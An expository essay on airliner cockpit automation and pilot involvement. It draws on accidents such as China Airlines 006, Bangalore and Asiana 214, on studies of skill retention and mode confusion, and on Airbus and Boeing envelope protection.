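The aircraft was nearly ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles, at 41,000 feet, with 274 people aboard. The autopilot was steering, and a linked computer was controlling altitude and thrust. Shortly after 10:10 Pacific time, turbulence raised the airspeed and the computer reduced power. When it increased power again, three engines responded but the fourth, the outermost on the right wing, did not. At about 10:12:42, that engine went out.

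Because the aircraft had lost thrust on the right, it tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot would normally push the left rudder pedal to correct this, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the surfaces on the wings that control roll, so it turned the control wheel to the left. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to keep the wings level. The wheel was about 7 degrees to the left at 10:12:30 and about 20 degrees half a minute later. At 10:13:43 it reached 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply.

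The right wing then began to drop. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed and had told the flight engineer to restart the engine, although a restart was unlikely to work above 30,000 feet. At about 10:14:30, with the aircraft already banked more than 20 degrees to the right, he changed the autopilot's mode to lower the nose. When that failed to restore the speed, he disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50, with the aircraft banked 64 degrees.

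In the next 33 seconds, the aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet. It entered cloud, rolled through a full turn and at one point was diving at almost 70 degrees. The pilots thought their attitude displays had failed. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, then levelled off near 9,500 feet. The recovery imposed loads of about 5 g, and large parts of the tailplane broke away. Two people were seriously injured, but everyone survived.

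The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. That is a fair description of the first minute after the engine went out. The wings stayed nearly level, and the only signs that the situation was getting worse were the airspeed and the turned control wheel, which the captain did not normally check. The description is less accurate for the next 52 seconds, when the display beside his airspeed indicator plainly showed the bank growing.

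There were also problems besides the automation. The same engine had lost thrust on two recent flights, though those crews had coped. It was 2:14 a.m. in Taipei, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime, and he had slept for about two hours during the flight. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had not impaired him, since he was alert to the engine problem and the loss of speed. But fixating on one instrument and missing the one next to it could also be a sign of fatigue.

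The accident shows how delegation can leave a pilot ignorant of the aircraft's condition. The NTSB thought the captain would probably have noticed the imbalance if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to make the corrections himself. Management by consent would not have helped, because the autopilot never moved on to a new phase of flight that needed approval. It kept making larger corrections until it reached the limit of its control. Boeing's training manual already contained a remedy, which was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disconnect the autopilot. A warning that the wheel was near its limit might also have worked.

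This captain was not unusual in leaving the automation on. The NTSB described crews as reluctant to disconnect a system even when it was not doing what they had asked. It cited two DC-10s that ran off the end of the runway, at Boston in 1982 and New York in 1984, after their crews let the automatic throttles hold a speed well above the one they had selected.

### Help at the wrong time

A long cruise leaves pilots with too little to do, but automation can also overload them. Field studies had found extra work during climb and descent, and Billings attributed much of it to the flight management system. The system needs little attention until the flight plan changes, which happens most often near airports, where controllers are fitting many aircraft into a queue.

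If a controller moved an aircraft to a parallel runway late in its descent, the pilots in an older cockpit would retune a radio with a knob and turn the aircraft. With a flight management system, one of them may have to look down and type. The MD-11's system had 50 different screen pages arranged in branching trees. A study of another system of the same generation found several times as many sequences of pages as its manufacturer had planned for. If the computer rejected an entry, it did not display the reason.

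Earl Wiener's surveys of airline crews give this some support. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), a three-year study of Boeing 757 pilots at two US airlines, found that they were enthusiastic about the aircraft but divided over how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. His conference slides, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, reported that workload could rise or fall and that crews spent less time looking outside near airports. They also reported that physical work had shrunk while planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring had grown. These findings come from pilots' own accounts, so they show that the problem was familiar to crews but don't measure its size.

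Billings reported that an appreciable number of pilots preferred not to touch the flight management system below 10,000 feet during descent, so that they could watch for other traffic. They went back to giving the autopilot a heading and an altitude. This was sensible, but they lost some of the system's protection, such as its record of altitude restrictions, in the part of the flight where a mistake about altitude matters most.

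### Giving pilots something worth doing

Billings wanted automation to help most when workload was highest and somewhat less when it was lowest. On long flights, he thought designers should quite possibly give pilots more work. He suggested that the aircraft could require the pilots' consent at each new phase of flight. Pilots could also enter, or at least verify, the critical speeds for approach and landing, which the computer otherwise looks up. He also cited one airline's suggestion to give long-haul crews the tools to keep replanning the flight for better fuel economy.

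Billings also cited reports from Soviet scientists and physicians who had worked with cosmonauts on long missions. The cosmonauts became so intolerant of routine, repetitive tasks that their performance suffered badly, but they still responded to new and intellectually demanding tasks after many months. Pilots on a Pacific flight are far less confined, and Billings gave no figures, but the comparison suggests that the kind of work matters more than the amount.

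Billings had doubts about his own remedies. He wrote that pilots would resent tasks that existed only to prove they were still there, and would find ways to bypass them. Tasks had to be relevant to the flight, and pilots had to see their relevance. Replanning for fuel economy easily meets this standard, because a good answer improves the flight. Typing in a speed that the computer already has comes close to make-work, and it adds another chance for the typing errors he complained about elsewhere. Verifying the speed is quicker, but he suspected it would be less effective.

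Consent has a similar weakness. Billings insisted that it be informed, but said nobody yet knew how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. He was especially worried about plans to send controllers' instructions to aircraft as digital messages. A pilot could accept and load a new route in a single step but would have to negotiate to refuse it, so a busy pilot might accept a poor route.

Carelessness is only part of the problem. A pilot who has approved a thousand correct proposals has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and checking it thoroughly takes time from other work. The consent step in the A320's descent confirms that a pilot is awake and wants to go down now, but not that anyone has checked the altitude the aircraft will descend to. Billings's proposals for digital messages addressed this more directly. He wanted the system to show pilots the consequences of an instruction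 before they accepted it, and to let them negotiate one element, such as an altitude, without rejecting the whole. Consent means little when disagreeing is too much trouble, and both changes would make disagreeing easier.

### Which skills fade

Pilots need to stay involved partly because they may have to take over. Billings asked whether pilots could still manage an automated aircraft after its automation had degraded. In 1991 he saw no evidence that pilots needed more than a short period of extra hand flying to regain lost skill before moving to a less automated type.

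In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills, meaning reading the instruments and moving the controls, had lasted well. Their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly. Stephen Casner of NASA Ames compared the hand-eye skills to "tying shoes or riding a bike" in an interview with Inside Science.

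In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same split in working airline pilots, who fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a full flight simulator with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director, and by hand without one. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else.

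Hand flying held up reasonably well, although only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot, 11 of 48 by hand with the flight director and 7 of 48 by hand without it. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of automation in this phase, but with only 16 pilots, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Speed control was poor when pilots had to break off the approach and climb away by hand, and they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds.

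The pilots did much worse at the thinking part of the job. When they were asked to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb away without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

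The researchers then secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures and introduced some. When one altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked on it, but 12 of the 16 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. In the hardest test, all the airspeed indicators gave false readings. Fifteen pilots slowed down so far that they set off the stall warning. Most lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust in response to the first warning, and half of the group set off the warning four times or more.

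These failures are the closest the study comes to an experiment on sudden takeover, and they show that pilots often had difficulty diagnosing the problem. They usually knew that something was wrong, but they lacked a reliable habit of comparing instruments and working out which one to believe.

### Wandering thoughts

Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots kept their cognitive skills if they followed what the automation was doing, and lost them if they set it and forgot about it. The pilots' thoughts strayed from the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7 per cent when they flew by hand with a flight director and 6.9 per cent without one. The phase of flight may explain part of the difference, because the pilots used the autopilot only for the arrival but also flew the busier approach and climb away by hand.

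Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Wandering thoughts correlated more strongly with repeated stall warnings (0.76) but had no significant correlation with errors in hand flying. One would expect this pattern if inattention weakens cognitive skill but not hand-eye skill.

The correlation of 0.56 comes from only 16 people, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The study also measured attention and skill on the same day, so it cannot show that years of daydreaming caused the errors. Pilots who were weaker to begin with might both make more mistakes and find it harder to follow the flight. Researchers would have to track the same pilots for years to separate these explanations.

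### Design, training and airline policy

Design can keep a pilot involved only up to a point, because it cannot make the pilot think about what the automation is doing during the hours when it requires no action. A designer can require an action, choose one that affects the flight and show the pilot what will follow from it. The designer can also leave more of the flying to the pilot, the only measure clearly associated with closer attention in the simulator study. But pilots flying by hand held their speeds less accurately on the arrival, and flying an airliner entirely by hand is more tiring on a ten-hour flight.

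Airlines have more influence than manufacturers over whether pilots stay involved. Many let their pilots switch the automation off for practice, but this had little effect on the pilots in the simulator study. Eleven of the 16 sometimes flew without the autopilot but kept the flight director, which still showed them how to steer. None practised navigating by beacons alone. Airlines can also have an incentive to keep the automation on. China Airlines encouraged its crews to use the computer that managed height and thrust because it saved fuel.

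Training helps if it covers the right skills. Casner and colleagues recommended some extra hand flying without the flight director and more frequent practice at navigation and diagnosis, perhaps on ordinary computers, which would be much cheaper than a full simulator. Pilots who said their airline training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better in the failure tests than those who did not. The researchers suggested that this practice might cover only a few familiar faults.

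Airlines already have one procedure that meets Billings's standard for a relevant task. When the flight management computer calculates where to begin the descent, pilots are supposed to check the answer with a rough calculation of their own. The check can catch an error, exercises the skill that fades fastest, and requires no new equipment. But it depends on the pilot doing the calculation before looking at the computer's answer, and the researchers were unsure whether people could learn to closely monitor a system that almost never fails.

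All 16 pilots had also learned to fly on basic instruments before they moved to automated airliners. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result for hand flying might not hold if airlines and flying schools emphasized those skills less early in training. Billings had raised the same concern in 1991 about pilots whose first airliner would be highly automated.

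## What must automation tell the pilot, and can it be made predictable?

Even attentive, well-practised pilots may not know what an automatic system is about to do. Billings's principles require pilots to be informed and automation to be predictable, but designers also need to know what that means for a particular display or autopilot mode. Billings's 1991 memorandum therefore lists ten attributes that human-centered automation should have. He paired them, as Delmar Fadden had suggested, because improving one attribute often makes its partner harder to achieve.

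### Billings's ten attributes

Automation should be accountable, meaning that the pilot can get a reason for what it does, and subordinate, meaning that the pilot can easily countermand it. Pilots have no time to ask for reasons in an emergency, so the explanation has to come early. A collision avoidance system, for example, displays nearby traffic before it instructs the pilot to climb or descend. Billings cited an autopilot mode that let an aircraft descend at idle thrust without regard to the minimum safe altitude as a failure of subordination. The two requirements are in tension because pilots need explanations only when automation acts without direct orders, and that independence makes it harder to keep subordinate.

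Predictability conflicts with adaptability, the ability to change behavior with circumstances. Some high-performance aircraft climbed so fast towards a selected altitude that their pilots doubted the autopilot would level off in time. They intervened to slow the climb, which disabled the autopilot's leveling-off function. That function had been working properly, so Billings concluded that automation must be predictable and must also appear predictable to the pilot. He illustrated the drawback of adaptability with a wide-body airliner that landed in 1976 in control wheel steering, a mode in which the pilot's movements of the wheel go through the autopilot. The crew had not noticed that the mode was still on. The aircraft seemed to hang in the air with its nose 14 degrees up, and its tail struck the runway. Some airlines disabled this mode on new aircraft to give their crews fewer options.

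Comprehensible automation is simple enough for pilots to understand, or at least has a simplified description they can rely on. Billings noted that pilots moving to advanced aircraft spent much of their extra training time learning the automation. Flexible automation suits pilots with different experience and habits. Billings imagined pilots carrying a cassette to set up the cockpit displays to their liking. But extra options make a system harder to understand. Pilots of advanced military strike aircraft usually used only some of their attack modes, and became extremely proficient at those.

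The fourth trade-off is between dependability and informativeness. One autopilot occasionally turned the aircraft away from the runway while capturing the radio beam that led to it, and pilots lost trust in it regardless of the cause. Billings thought it might be better to leave out a useful function than to offer it before it was reliable. Since no system is perfectly dependable, each has to report its own status, but every extra item of information can be wrong or go unnoticed. The crew of a 737 that crashed on takeoff from LaGuardia, for example, did not notice that its rudder trim was in an extreme position.

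Error resistance and error tolerance are complementary: resistance makes a mistake harder to commit, for instance by requiring confirmation before an irreversible action, while tolerance keeps a mistake from doing harm. As an example of tolerance, a computer could flag a western longitude that a pilot has entered between two eastern ones, before the aircraft starts flying towards it. The two can overlap. Billings discussed a check for pilots shutting the fuel valves to both engines of a twin-engine aircraft in flight, which had happened at least twice. He placed this check under tolerance, but it would also prevent the mistake.

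Designers cannot tell from the list how much of one attribute to give up for more of another. Billings wanted compromises to favour keeping the pilot involved, and he thought that only trials with pilots of differing skill could prove that a compromise worked. Manufacturers often had to run those trials late in development, under extreme pressure to deliver the aircraft.

### Mode confusion

Predictability is hardest to achieve in a system with many modes, because the same pilot action can have different results depending on the mode. Rosenkrans (2008), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, defined mode confusion as either believing the system is in one mode when it is in another or not fully understanding how it behaves in certain modes.

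The crew of an A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people, were apparently mistaken about the autopilot's mode. According to Rudisill, the autopilot was set to control the rate of descent, and the figures on the panel meant 3,300 feet per minute. In the mode crews normally used, the same figures would have meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. Airbus later redesigned the panel.

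A clearer label can help pilots who do not know which mode is active, but it helps less when they know the mode and do not understand how it will affect the aircraft.

### The A320 at Bangalore

On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 crashed just short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people aboard. Twenty-four seconds before the crash, one of the pilots had said which mode the automation was in.

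The way the A320 divides control of speed between the engines and the aircraft's pitch was central to the accident. In speed mode, the automatic throttle varies the thrust to hold a target speed. In open descent mode, the engines stay at idle, and the aircraft keeps its speed only if its nose is low enough. A pilot flying by hand in open descent therefore has to follow the flight director's pitch commands, or the speed will drift. Speed mode is the correct mode for the last part of an approach.

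The FAA's *Airbus A320-231*, a case study of the accident, reconstructs the approach from flight recorder data. The weather was good, and the captain was flying by hand under the supervision of a check pilot. At 512 feet above the ground, 35 seconds before impact, the captain asked for a descent rate of 700 feet per minute. The check pilot probably turned the wrong knob and selected an altitude of 700 feet, well below the runway. The aircraft entered open descent, and the engines went to idle.

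The flight recorder did not store the knob's setting, so nobody could be certain how it had been set. Bhat (1990), in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN*, concluded that investigators could not identify why the mode had changed. The Indian government accepted Bhat's finding on the cause of the crash, but said the mode had most probably changed because a pilot had turned the wrong knob.

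If so, the design made a small slip much more dangerous. A pilot normally began an open descent by setting a lower altitude and then pulling the knob. But the aircraft had just started to level off at an altitude the crew had probably selected earlier, and during that maneuver a new altitude setting could change the mode without a pull. The captain had asked twice for 6,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. If the check pilot had set it, the aircraft could not have entered open descent, because it was already below 6,000 feet.

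Eleven seconds after the engines went to idle, the check pilot remarked that the aircraft was in idle open descent. It was at 300 feet and 7 knots below its target speed of 132 knots. The inquiry concluded that full thrust at any time in the next 14 seconds would have prevented the crash. Instead, the pilots focused on the flight directors. Switching both off would have restored speed mode, but the captain switched off only his own. The other stayed on even after the check pilot pointed it out.

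The speed fell by about a knot per second, and neither pilot mentioned it. About seven seconds before impact, the aircraft's low-speed protection commanded full thrust, which the engines needed about eight seconds to deliver.

Bhat blamed the pilots for not moving the throttles even though they knew the mode. The criticism is fair, since a pilot can push the throttles forward without knowing anything about modes, but it does not explain why two experienced pilots investigated the mode before they dealt with the speed. They may have known its name without immediately understanding what it was doing to the aircraft.

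The inquiry also found that the cockpit did not emphasize important information enough. It praised the speed display, but no warning sounded when the automatic throttle reduced thrust to idle on approach. The display showed open descent in green, even though the mode was dangerous at that height. The pilots also could not see or feel the change in thrust in the levers, because an A320's levers do not move when the computer adjusts the engines.

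Airbus changed the logic so that a new altitude setting alone would no longer start an open descent during levelling off. It also made the automatic throttle return to speed mode if the aircraft slowed to the lowest speed a pilot can select. This guards against a repeat of the accident, but it adds another mode change that no pilot has commanded. Airbus also told operators not to use open descent with the autopilot or flight directors below 500 feet. It did not adopt Bhat's suggestion to replace the vertical speed knob with a wheel, which a pilot would be less likely to mistake for the altitude knob.

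### The 777 at San Francisco

In the 1990s, some people saw this as an Airbus problem. A 1995 review reprinted in the Guild of Air Pilots and Air Navigators' *The Future Flight Deck* counted 15 serious "automation accidents" in seven years, 13 of them involving Airbus aircraft. The reviewer offered this as a personal opinion and did not explain how he chose the accidents.

A Boeing aircraft later crashed in a similar way. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people aboard, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reports that the aircraft was too high on the approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to a selected altitude. According to an account published by the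 Flight Safety Foundation, he had apparently forgotten that he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

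At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the right speed, 137 knots, but it was still slowing. The engines were at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the required 700 or so. At around 200 feet, the crew realized they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

FlightGlobal reported that the pilot told investigators he was "astonished" that the automatic throttle had not maintained speed. He had thought it would take over again after he overrode it. Other pilots of the 777 and the newer 787 had misunderstood the system in similar ways.

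The accident closely resembled the one at Bangalore. Both crews were making a visual approach in good weather, with an instructor or check pilot supervising a captain who was new to the aircraft. In both aircraft, the engines stayed at idle while the pilots expected the automation to control the speed. Both crews also missed the same remedy, which was to have both flight directors off at once. The NTSB found that this would have returned the 777's automatic throttle to speed mode. The instructor loosely followed an informal Asiana practice of switching both off and then one back on, but the two switches were never off together.

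The NTSB put most of the blame on the crew for mismanaging the descent, failing to monitor speed and responding too late. Fatigue and poor training in visual approaches also contributed. But the board also blamed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not adequately described. It said the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the system, and wanted simpler design and better training. Asiana argued that its pilots had reasonably relied on the automatic throttle. The airline had an interest in saying so, but KQED reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

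The 777's logic was completely regular, so an engineer with the specification could have said in advance what the throttle would do at every step. But the pilot who had to rely on it found it unpredictable, and Billings's principle requires automation to be predictable to the pilot.

### How often automation surprises pilots

Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University investigated how common such misunderstandings are, which two accidents 23 years apart cannot show. They worked first with pilots of the Boeing 737-300 and later with pilots of the A320. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) combined a study of pilots' experience with the flight management system in airline service and an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and kept track of it.

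The pilots were proficient at standard tasks, but even with considerable airline experience they had trouble following what the system was doing in certain situations. Sarter and Woods also found gaps in their understanding of how its functions fitted together. According to Rudisill's summary of the survey, a significant number of pilots still encountered surprises and did not understand every mode after a year on the aircraft. The surprises involved vertical navigation, data entry, partial failures and seldom-used features.

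Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together this work, their later studies and other researchers' results. Their most useful finding is that crews generally discover they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started down, rather than from the displays that report the automation's status. By then, they may have little time to correct the problem.

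The automation was most likely to surprise pilots when it acted without an immediate command, the pilot did not fully understand how it worked, and the cockpit gave weak feedback about what it was doing. Most of the resulting errors in airline service had no significant consequences, because crews caught them or the circumstances were forgiving.

This evidence shows that the problem is real and does not come only from poor pilots. It is less reliable for judging how often the problem occurs, because surveys depend on what pilots remember and choose to mention, and crews in a simulator may face awkward situations more often than they would in service.

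Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed 184 incidents that crews had reported confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to the review reprinted by the Guild of Air Pilots and Air Navigators, 75 per cent of them arose from the vertical automation and few from the horizontal. Reporting is voluntary, and an altitude error may be more likely to alarm a crew or controller than a small sideways deviation, so the figure does not measure how much riskier vertical navigation is.

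Still, it fits both accidents and the survey, and it has a plausible explanation. Pilots of modern airliners have an electronic map that shows where the aircraft is and where it will go next. When the MIT researchers did their work, pilots had nothing comparable for height. They had to work out the vertical path from a target altitude, a speed, a rate of descent and abbreviated mode names. Woods and Sarter recommended a display of the vertical profile for this reason, though they warned it would be much harder to design than the map.

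### Too much automation or too little feedback?

All four properties that Billings blamed for such problems in 1996 were present at Bangalore. The A320's automation was complex, with enough modes and exceptions that changing the altitude setting had one effect in ordinary flight and another while the aircraft was levelling off. It was coupled, in that the altitude knob also altered the control of thrust. It was autonomous, and had begun to level off without an immediate command, which put the aircraft in the phase where the slip mattered. It was also opaque, because it showed the result in a few green letters.

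The properties make one another worse. Pilots can cope with an automatic change if they can see it happen, and a simple system needs little explanation. Woods and Sarter thought that better feedback could generally offset greater complexity, and that giving machines more autonomy without making them easier to observe would lead to surprises.

Complexity is difficult to reduce because it builds up without anyone choosing it, as manufacturers add modes to satisfy different airlines. Each addition may be reasonable. Airlines then teach only the "basic" modes, but they disagree about which modes are basic. Modes with the same purpose also have different names on different aircraft. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that designers were building a system that took longer to learn than the airline had for training.

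In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the fault lies almost entirely in poor feedback, not in automation itself. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. The captain has stopped flying in both cases. But if an engine slowly loses power, as on China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot compensates silently, whereas the first officer would probably say that the aircraft needed more and more correction and wonder why.

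Norman supported this with a 1987 report from the crew of a three-engined airliner. The flight engineer noticed that the fuel level was dropping in a tank that should not have been in use and told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing. The captain then saw that the autopilot was holding the control wheel to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from one wing, and the autopilot had been quietly correcting the imbalance. The engineer had not known what was wrong, but his remark prompted the crew to look for the cause.

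Norman used the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod to show that silence is dangerous even without automation. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack, and did not answer when the first officer said they were too low. The first officer did not find this unusual because the captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever answered. When captains feigned incapacity during an approach in a United Airlines simulator study, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

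This last evidence complicates Norman's comparison, because it shows that human colleagues often fail to speak up or act. The accidents at Bangalore and San Francisco raise the same problem. The check pilot at Bangalore commented on something odd, as Norman's ideal first officer would, but the comment led to a discussion about flight directors. Three people in the 777 at San Francisco could have remarked on the word HOLD, but none did.

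Norman acknowledged that the information had technically been available in his cases. He argued that feedback must draw people's attention to what matters, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide such feedback. Woods and Sarter later made the same distinction between data that is merely available and data a pilot can readily interpret. They wanted displays to emphasise changes, show what the automation would do next and reveal anything abnormal at a glance. Telling pilots to look harder at the existing mode labels generally did not work.

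Norman was right that a design shouldn't be judged by whether it adds or removes automation, but feedback alone cannot make a system predictable. The pilot at San Francisco believed that the throttle would resume control of the speed after his override. A more prominent HOLD label would have helped him only if he knew that HOLD meant the throttle would not resume control. The system also needs few enough rules for pilots to learn and recall under pressure. Norman's remedy allowed for this. He thought that the automation of his day was at an awkward intermediate level, and that designers should make it either more intelligent, so that it could communicate properly, or less intelligent.

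### Why more warnings can mean less trust

Norman and Billings were both wary of adding warnings, the obvious response to a missed change, and simple arithmetic shows why.

Suppose a hazard arises on 1 flight in 10,000. A warning device detects it 99 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of flights without the hazard. Over a million flights, the results would be roughly as follows:

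| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No hazard | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,099 | 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alerts, about 9 per cent, are real. Safe flights outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate on safe flights produces most of the alerts.

A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would get a false alarm from this device about once every two years and a real alarm about once every 20 years. If the manufacturer installs ten such devices, each for a different hazard, the pilot gets about five false alarms a year. The pilot is better informed because the devices cover more hazards, but also has far more experience of false alarms.

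Ignoring the alert would still be a mistake, because it means the probability of the hazard is 9 per cent rather than 0.01 per cent, and breaking off an approach does much less harm than hitting a mountain. But people learn from what happened the last few times rather than from such calculations. Billings recalled that early ground proximity warning systems gave many false alarms, and that some crews distrusted genuine warnings, with tragic results. Similar distrust of collision avoidance systems was starting to develop in 1991. After a small number of apparently paradoxical instructions, some people in aviation wanted to switch off the part of the system that told pilots which way to go.

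If designers cut the false alarm rate in the example to 0.01 per cent and the device still detected 99 per cent of hazards, about half the alerts would be real. In practice, making a device less sensitive to reduce false alarms usually makes it miss more hazards too. A more elaborate calculation might avoid this, but Billings thought the added complexity would make the device itself less reliable.

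The inquiry at Bangalore and the Indian government disagreed over this trade-off. Bhat proposed an audible warning whenever the speed fell more than 5 knots below the target. On the accident flight, it would have sounded about 25 seconds before impact, in ample time. According to the FAA case study, the government rejected the proposal because it thought too many warnings would only confuse pilots. Gusts can easily reduce an aircraft's speed by 5 knots for a moment, so the warning might well have sounded on many safe approaches.

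The 777 at San Francisco had a low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it to prevent stalls in cruise, and the NTSB concluded that such alerts may be ineffective on approach. An aircraft that is slow at 35,000 feet can descend to regain speed, but one at 200 feet with its engines at idle has no height to spare and must wait several seconds for thrust. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) therefore asked the FAA to have specialists develop requirements for a context-dependent low-speed alert. The board suggested that the alert's threshold might need to account for airspeed, altitude and engine response time.

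## How do Airbus and Boeing aircraft limit what a pilot can do?

A low-speed alert leaves the pilot to correct the problem, but fly-by-wire computers can also resist a dangerous command or stop it from taking full effect. Envelope protection covers any function that warns, resists or stops a pilot who is about to leave the flight envelope. A hard limit is a boundary that the pilot cannot cross while the protecting system is working, whereas the aircraft resists crossing a soft limit but the pilot can override it with more force.

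Airbus gave the A320 hard limits. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, and kept them for the 787. McDonnell Douglas also used soft limits on the MD-11, although in other ways it let that aircraft's computers do more without the pilot.

### What the A320's stick commands

A control law is the rule by which flight control computers turn a pilot's input into movement of the control surfaces. In an older airliner, pulling the control column back moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tailplane, by a corresponding amount, and the effect on the aircraft depends on its speed. The A320 has a small sidestick beside the pilot's seat instead. Under normal law, which applies when the system is working properly, pulling the stick back commands a load factor, and the computers move the elevator as far as necessary to produce it. When the stick is centred, they hold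 about 1 g and the aircraft roughly keeps to its path. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. When the pilot centres the stick, the aircraft holds its bank angle if it is no more than 33 degrees, but the pilot must keep the stick deflected to hold a steeper bank.

The pilot can command anything within the limits. *A320 Limitations*, a reference sheet for pilots, lists permitted load factors of -1 g to +2.5 g with the flaps and slats retracted, and 0 g to +2 g otherwise. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1988) for the A320 set out what the US regulator required of such limits.

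| | A320 limit in normal law | What the FAA required |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps and slats retracted | -1 g to +2.5 g | Room for at least -0.5 g to +2.5 g |
| Load factor, flaps or slats extended | 0 g to +2 g | Room for at least 0 g to +2 g |
| Bank | 67 degrees | Pilot must be able to reach 65 degrees |
| Pitch | 30 degrees up (25 at low speed), 15 degrees down | Enough for normal and emergency manoeuvres |
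| Angle of attack | Just short of the stall | Suitable handling while slowing to the limit |
| High speed | Computers recover the aircraft from an overspeed | No interference below the speed that sets off the overspeed warning |

The FAA's figures are minimums, so they guarantee the pilot some freedom. The agency did not require a load limit. If a manufacturer set one above the structure's design load, the FAA wanted a strong feel in the stick to deter pilots from exceeding the design load by accident, which amounts to a soft limit. One commenter asked for a way to override the A320's limits and said studies showed that pilots wanted this. The FAA replied that the limits were already "broad enough to satisfy safe and controllable maneuvering."

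The limits on bank and load are consistent with each other. A level turn requires a load factor of 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, which reaches 2.5 g at about 66 degrees. An A320 banked more steeply could not hold its altitude without exceeding its load limit.

Speed determines whether the pilot reaches the load limit or the angle of attack limit first. The greatest load factor a wing can produce before it stalls is the square of the ratio of the aircraft's speed to its stalling speed in level flight. An airliner on approach at 1.23 times its stalling speed, the minimum the FAA set for the A320, can pull only about 1.5 g. The wing can produce 2.5 g only above about 1.6 times the stalling speed, so the load limit has no effect on a slow aircraft near the ground.

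At low speed, the computers limit the angle of attack. Once the angle passes a set value, the stick commands angle of attack instead of load factor, and pulling it fully back commands the largest angle they allow. The FAA accepted that the A320 needed no stall warning while this limiter was working, and Airbus's test pilots had to switch it off to measure the true stalling speeds. A related function, alpha floor (alpha is the usual symbol for angle of attack), commands full thrust when the angle gets too large, wherever the thrust levers are. Alpha floor was the low-speed protection that acted too late at Bangalore. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the A321neo XLR, a recent long-range member of the A320 family, describe the same two functions.

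A hard limit can be weaker than its designers intended. In 2019 the FAA issued a directive covering two A320neo models after analysis and laboratory tests showed that their angle of attack protection was less effective in certain configurations and manoeuvres, which could let the nose rise too far.

### How the protections drop away

The computers can enforce limits only if they have power and reliable data. Airbus says normal law keeps its protections after any single system failure, but that some combinations of failures remove some or all of them. The aircraft then switches to a simpler control law.

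The A320 enters alternate law after certain double or triple failures, according to FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*. In alternate law, the aircraft keeps its load limit but loses the hard limits on pitch and bank. Near the stall, an audible warning sounds, and a gentle nose-down tendency that the pilot can override replaces the hard limit. An A320 in alternate law therefore has soft limits at low speed, much as a Boeing does.

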